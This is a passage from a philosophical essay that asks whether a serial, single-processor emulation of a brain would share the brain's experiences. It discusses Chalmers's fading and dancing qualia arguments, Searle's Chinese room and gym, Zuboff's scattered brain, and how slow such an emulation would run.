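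The studies of sleep and anesthesia compare brains whose areas affect one another strongly with those whose areas do so weakly. Both kinds of brain belong in the left column of the table, and none of the studies includes anything from the right column. The studies are good evidence that consciousness in people requires effective communication between brain areas, but an emulation might preserve that communication.

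Bennett proposes building two machines that follow the same update rule and give the same reports, one updating its parts together and the other in turn. Researchers could then check whether the ingredients of a supposed experience ever coincide in each machine. This experiment varies the relevant factor, the timing of the updates, but researchers could not tell from matching reports whether only one machine has the experience. The unfolding argument raises the same problem.

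A study of people would at least start with subjects known to be conscious. Suppose researchers could control two brain areas that contribute to seeing a moving red square, one for color and one for motion. In one condition, the areas would take turns being active, and a device would store the signals from each area and deliver them when the other became active. In another condition, both areas would be active together, but each would receive signals recorded earlier, so that neither affected the other. The researchers would have to keep the total activity and the delays as similar as possible across conditions, and no current method gives enough control to do all this.

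If people still reported an ordinary moving red square when the areas took turns, that would be evidence that the areas' contributions need not coincide. This inference depends on trusting what people report, as do Melloni and colleagues' conclusions. However, many neurons within each area would still be working at once, so the result would not extend directly to a machine with one processor.

The opposite result would be harder to interpret. If people reported seeing the color and the motion as separate, then alternating the two areas' activity must have changed how those areas affected the rest of the brain, including the parts that control speech. The researchers would have changed the brain's causal interactions as well as its timing, and could not tell which change had altered the experience.

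## Replacing a brain's parts one by one until a single processor does all the work

Instead of looking for a change in what people report, Chalmers imagines changing a brain in small steps while everything the person does and judges stays the same, and asks whether the experience could change anyway. The core of the argument is in Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, where "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, gives the fullest version of the last steps, which turn a parallel brain into a serial machine:

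1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a silicon chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. They do the same to its neighbors, and eventually to the whole brain.
2. Instead of chips, they could use tiny demons. Each demon receives signals from its neighbors, works out what the neuron would have done, and passes the result on.
3. One demon takes over the work of the demon next to it. It records the states of both neurons on slips of paper, which stay where the neurons were.
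4. The demons keep merging until a single one dashes around the skull, updating billions of slips in turn.

Chalmers argues that the person's experience stays the same throughout the replacement. If he is right, a serial emulation of a brain has the same experiences as the brain.

### Fading and dancing qualia

Suppose a silicon copy of a brain, which Chalmers calls Robot, has the brain's organization but no experience. The series of partly replaced brains then begins with rich experience and ends with none. Either experience vanishes at a single replacement or it fades along the way.

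If conscious experience vanished at a single replacement, swapping one neuron for its chip and back again would turn a whole field of experience off and on. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because the fundamental laws we know contain no such jumps and the point where the jump occurred would be arbitrary.

Chalmers imagines Joe, a person halfway along the series, at a basketball game. If experience faded along the series, Joe would exclaim about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experience only pale pink and murky brown. He would complain about the noise but experience only a distant rumble. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. In ordinary cases of fading, such as falling asleep, people's abilities fade too. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience probably hasn't faded, and that Robot is therefore conscious.

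The argument differs from the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand because it does not assume that one neuron can never make the difference between experience and none. Chalmers considers the possibility that experience declines gradually, and rejects it because of what it would imply about Joe.

The fading argument leaves open whether Robot sees blue where the original person sees red, and the dancing argument is meant to rule this out. If Robot did see blue, and one compared the brains at every ten percent of the replacement, some neighboring pair would have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue. Surgeons could install the silicon circuit from one of these brains next to the matching neural circuit in the other, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue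 or back. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person would never pause, look surprised or come to believe that anything had happened. Chalmers thinks someone paying full attention could not miss such a change.

Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but he now prefers the fading one, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025).

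### What changes when two demons become one

Replacing neurons with chips or demons leaves all the units working at the same time. The system becomes serial only when these replacements are merged. In the three-unit network, for example, one demon could take over A and B, and then C.

| Demons | Most units computed at once | Links passing through the busiest demon | Successor of 001 |
|---|---|---|---|
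| Three, one for each unit | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| Two, one of them for A and B | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| One | 1 | 6 | 100 |

The last column is correct only if the demons use double buffering, which keeps old and new states on separate slips. Chalmers describes one slip per neuron and doesn't mention double buffering, but it requires only a second set of slips.

The mergers remove simultaneous updating and separate causal paths. Chalmers says the system's organization survives because the slips still affect one another, although they do so through the demon. Someone who thinks organization includes separate paths or simultaneous updates would disagree. If the argument depended on Chalmers's claim about organization, it would be largely circular.

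The argument seems to need only that the subject's judgments stay the same while the experience supposedly fades. If merging the demons made a person's experience fade, the slips would still go through the same states, and the person would be as badly mistaken as Joe, whether or not we say that the merged system has the same organization.

However, "judgments" has to mean more than what the person says. One could replace a neuron with a table of its responses, then do the same for larger and larger groups, until a single table produced all of the person's behavior. The person's reports would never change, but Chalmers accepts that such a table might have no mind. He treats a judgment as an internal state with certain causes and effects. The table eliminates those states, whereas the mergers keep each neuron's state on its own slip, where it still affects the others.

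An opponent could reply that judgments fade along with experience. Someone halfway through the mergers would then not be mistaken, because he would be losing his beliefs too, even as he kept speaking as before. But the opponent would have to say that a belief can disappear when two demons become one, even though all the states involved keep the same causes and effects from one network step to the next. That seems harder to defend than the claim that an experience can disappear, because beliefs are much more plausibly defined by what they do. The argument therefore assumes that merging preserves beliefs, which is a weaker claim than its conclusion that merging preserves experience.

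The mergers are also a problem for anyone who thinks the parts of an experience must be active at the same time. If an experience requires a million units working at once, it ends when the number of demons falls from 1,000,000 to 999,999. If a person's experiences require different numbers of units, they disappear one by one, and the person doesn't notice that most of them are gone.

The dancing argument works only if each switch affects a small part of the system, because a larger change might create a new person with no earlier experience to compare with. Merging the last two demons changes how half the brain works, but they can avoid this by handing over a few slips at a time.

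### The room, the gym and the scattered brain

The final system, with one demon and many slips of paper, closely resembles Searle's Chinese room. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book that tells him which symbols to hand back. Searle argues that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, no computer can understand it just by running a program. His version for parallel networks is the Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's nodes and synapses. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese either. Searle adds that the men would produce the same results as one man following a rule book.

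Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, so it is irrelevant that no man in the gym understands Chinese. They add that with one person for each connection, the gym would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths, because a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over 1,000 connections each. If someone did build such a system, with all its pathways modeled on a brain's, they think the default assumption should be that it could think.

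The Churchlands agree with Searle that the man in the room, together with his rule book and symbols, does not understand Chinese. This is consistent with their view of the gym, even though merging the people in the gym would also leave one man. The original room runs a conventional program for manipulating symbols, whereas the merged gym would still have a record for every neuron. The Churchlands' main complaint about conventional programs is that they perform badly at tasks like recognizing a predator, which brains do quickly. Parallel networks are fast because all the connections in a layer work at once, and they keep working when a few connections fail. These are good reasons to build parallel machines, but not to think that a slow, faithful emulation of one would lack a mind.

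Searle and Chalmers both think that merging the workers makes no difference. Searle argues that the gym doesn't understand because the man in the room doesn't, while Chalmers starts with a conscious brain and concludes that the single demon's system is conscious too. They disagree about replacing the neurons, because Searle thinks that specific biological processes in the brain cause the mind. Searle's argument therefore doesn't support the idea that a parallel machine could have experiences that its serial emulation lacks.

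Searle and Chalmers also disagree about what the bits of paper contribute. In a letter that Dennett quotes in The New York Review of Books, Searle says they add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Chalmers answers that the slips form a physical system whose parts affect one another, and that the demon only helps them do this. In his view, any experience would belong to the whole system, not to the demon. Searle also considers a man who memorizes the rules and symbols, so that everything happens inside his head. Chalmers thinks one brain would then support two minds, and the man would not share the other mind's experiences.

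Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* also changes a brain step by step, but without preserving the causal connections between its parts. A young man's body is rotting, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath, where a machine can give him any experience by producing the right pattern of firing. After an accident splits the brain, they put the halves in separate baths. They later replace the connection between the halves with devices that deliver the impulses each half would have received from the other. They continue dividing the brain until every neuron has its own bath. The neurons still fire as they would have in the intact brain, but they no longer affect one another. If the firing alone is enough for the experience, it is hard to say why the neurons have to be close together, or why neurons firing in many different people could not produce the same experience.

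Zuboff's scattered neurons are like the tape players that reproduce the three-unit network's states. The neurons involved in the young man's judgments also fire as before, so if a judgment were only a pattern of firing, the fading argument would apply to the scattered brain. Chalmers can reject this case because, on his account, judgments have causes and effects. The single demon preserves these, since changing one slip changes what the demon writes on others.

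### How slow a single processor would be

The mergers also affect speed. Suppose a processor makes 10⁹ synaptic updates a second, each computing the effect of one synapse. If the emulation advances in steps of 1 millisecond, the processor can make 10⁶ updates per step. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses needs 1,000 to 10,000 updates per step, so the processor can emulate roughly 100 to 1,000 neurons in real time.

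The Churchlands' figures give about 10¹⁴ synapses for a whole brain.

| Part of the brain on one processor | Synapses | Time to compute 1 millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neurons with 1,000 synapses each | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| One percent | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| Half | 5 × 10¹³ | 14 hours |
| All of it | 10¹⁴ | 28 hours |

One second of the brain's activity takes 1,000 of these steps, so the processor needs 10⁸ seconds, or about three years.

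A half-replaced brain would therefore stop functioning normally. The living neurons would wait 14 hours for signals they need within a millisecond, and the charge they had built up would leak away long before the signals arrived. The person would therefore not carry on as usual with faded experiences. Chalmers's argument does not apply to such a brain, since its organization has changed.

Chalmers's demon would have to make 10¹⁷ updates a second. One could imagine a single processor that fast. A hundred million ordinary processors could do the same work, but the system would then be parallel again. Chalmers recognizes that one cannot swap in a circuit much faster or slower than the original, so he suggests performing the experiment on a version of the system slowed down or sped up to match.

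To turn a brain into a single ordinary processor, surgeons first replace every neuron with its own chip, which runs in real time. Engineers then slow all the chips, along with the signals from the body and surroundings, by a factor of 10⁸. Each step now lasts 28 hours, but a chip with 1,000 synapses needs only a microsecond of that time. The engineers can therefore move the work of more and more chips onto one processor without slowing the system any further. In this version, the speed changes only before the mergers begin, so one can consider the effects of slowness and of serial processing separately.

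The subject would not notice the slowdown, because their thoughts and any clock they could consult would slow down together. The fading argument then applies again. If slower systems had fainter experiences, a system running a thousand times slower than a person would be as wrong about its experiences as Joe is about his. Chalmers also thinks it would be arbitrary if a change of speed could turn red experiences into blue ones when no other change that preserves organization could.

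An example from Churchland and Churchland suggests more caution. They imagine a critic of the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves, who moves a magnet around in a dark room and sees no light. The magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is about 10¹⁵ times too low to see. The Churchlands use this to show that Searle's room could seem to lack understanding even if symbol manipulation were enough for it. The example also shows that slowing a process down can change it in an important way.

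The comparison with light is imperfect. The waves are invisible because our eyes respond only to faster ones, whereas every part of the slowed emulation slows down equally, so each still responds to the others as before. Speed would matter only if experience depended on the system's pace relative to something outside it, or on some absolute rate. Seth's concern about the timing between steps allows for this possibility. A combinatorial state automaton (CSA) does not specify how long its steps take, but that does not rule the possibility out, since the CSA might leave out something that matters. Still, nobody has given a good reason to think that one particular speed is necessary. According to the Churchlands, Searle also considers speed irrelevant, because being slow does not stop something from being a thinker.

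### Whether experience could change unnoticed

The strongest objection to the argument is that experience might change without the subject noticing. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considers a case in which the signal reaching the front of the brain stays exactly the same. He thinks it would not be absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience in this case, so the dancing argument fails. If noticing depends on such signals and the surgeons keep them the same, we should expect the person to notice nothing.

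Chalmers replies that the molecules in an ordinary person's brain change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. If experience depended on such details, our own experiences might be changing greatly all the time without our noticing. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that an attentive, rational person can notice a large change, and the objection gives up that assumption.

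This reply shows that the objection has an unwelcome consequence, but it does not refute it. Someone could hold that experience depends on a feature that is stable in normal brains, such as many neurons working at once, and that introspection is reliable only while that feature remains. The principle that people notice large changes is based on people with normal brains. Anyone who distrusts the final machine's reports about its experiences may see little reason to trust the reports of the intermediate systems. Running the experiment would not settle the disagreement, because both sides predict that the person will report no change.

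Searle suggests that the person might instead notice the change. As the silicon spreads, he goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears himself say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could correspond to the person's new belief that he is blind, or to his horror, because the remaining neurons behave as they always did and the chips behave like the neurons they replaced. This answer is convincing unless beliefs can change independently of what happens in the brain.

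Some people are wrong about their own experience. Blind people with Anton syndrome, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers thinks that their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired. Mogensen reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that calling Joe healthy merely because his brain has the right functional organization begs the question. If Joe's introspection is wrong about everything, one could reasonably say that it is malfunctioning.

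Mogensen offers a way to deny that Robot is conscious without accepting that experience either fades or suddenly disappears along the way. Suppose each experience is a single pattern of brain activity spread over many areas. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still brain activity. Halfway along, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, while he definitely has no other experience. He is therefore never a conscious person who mistakes pale pink for bright red. Mogensen's argument requires experience to have vague boundaries, which Chalmers and many other philosophers doubt. It also requires that the parts of an experience cannot survive alone. Otherwise, replacing only the visual areas would leave a person who was clearly conscious and did not notice that his visual experience was gone.

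Mogensen also defends the sudden disappearance of experience, using the example of someone who repeatedly writes the same sentence about bright yellow socks, more faintly each time. Each copy still describes the socks as bright yellow, but eventually the writing is so faint that no sentence is left. Similarly, an experience might keep its full content until the process that carries it becomes too degraded to carry any content at all.

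These replies concern the replacement of biological material, so they do not directly explain why experience would disappear during the mergers, when nothing biological remains. Someone who thinks minds need parallel processing could adapt the first reply, since it may be vague how many processors a system needs to count as parallel. That reply is harder to adapt to Bennett's postulate that the parts of an experience must all hold at one instant. Once the parts and the length of an instant are specified, a single merger can end an experience, and Bennett would have to accept that it disappears suddenly.
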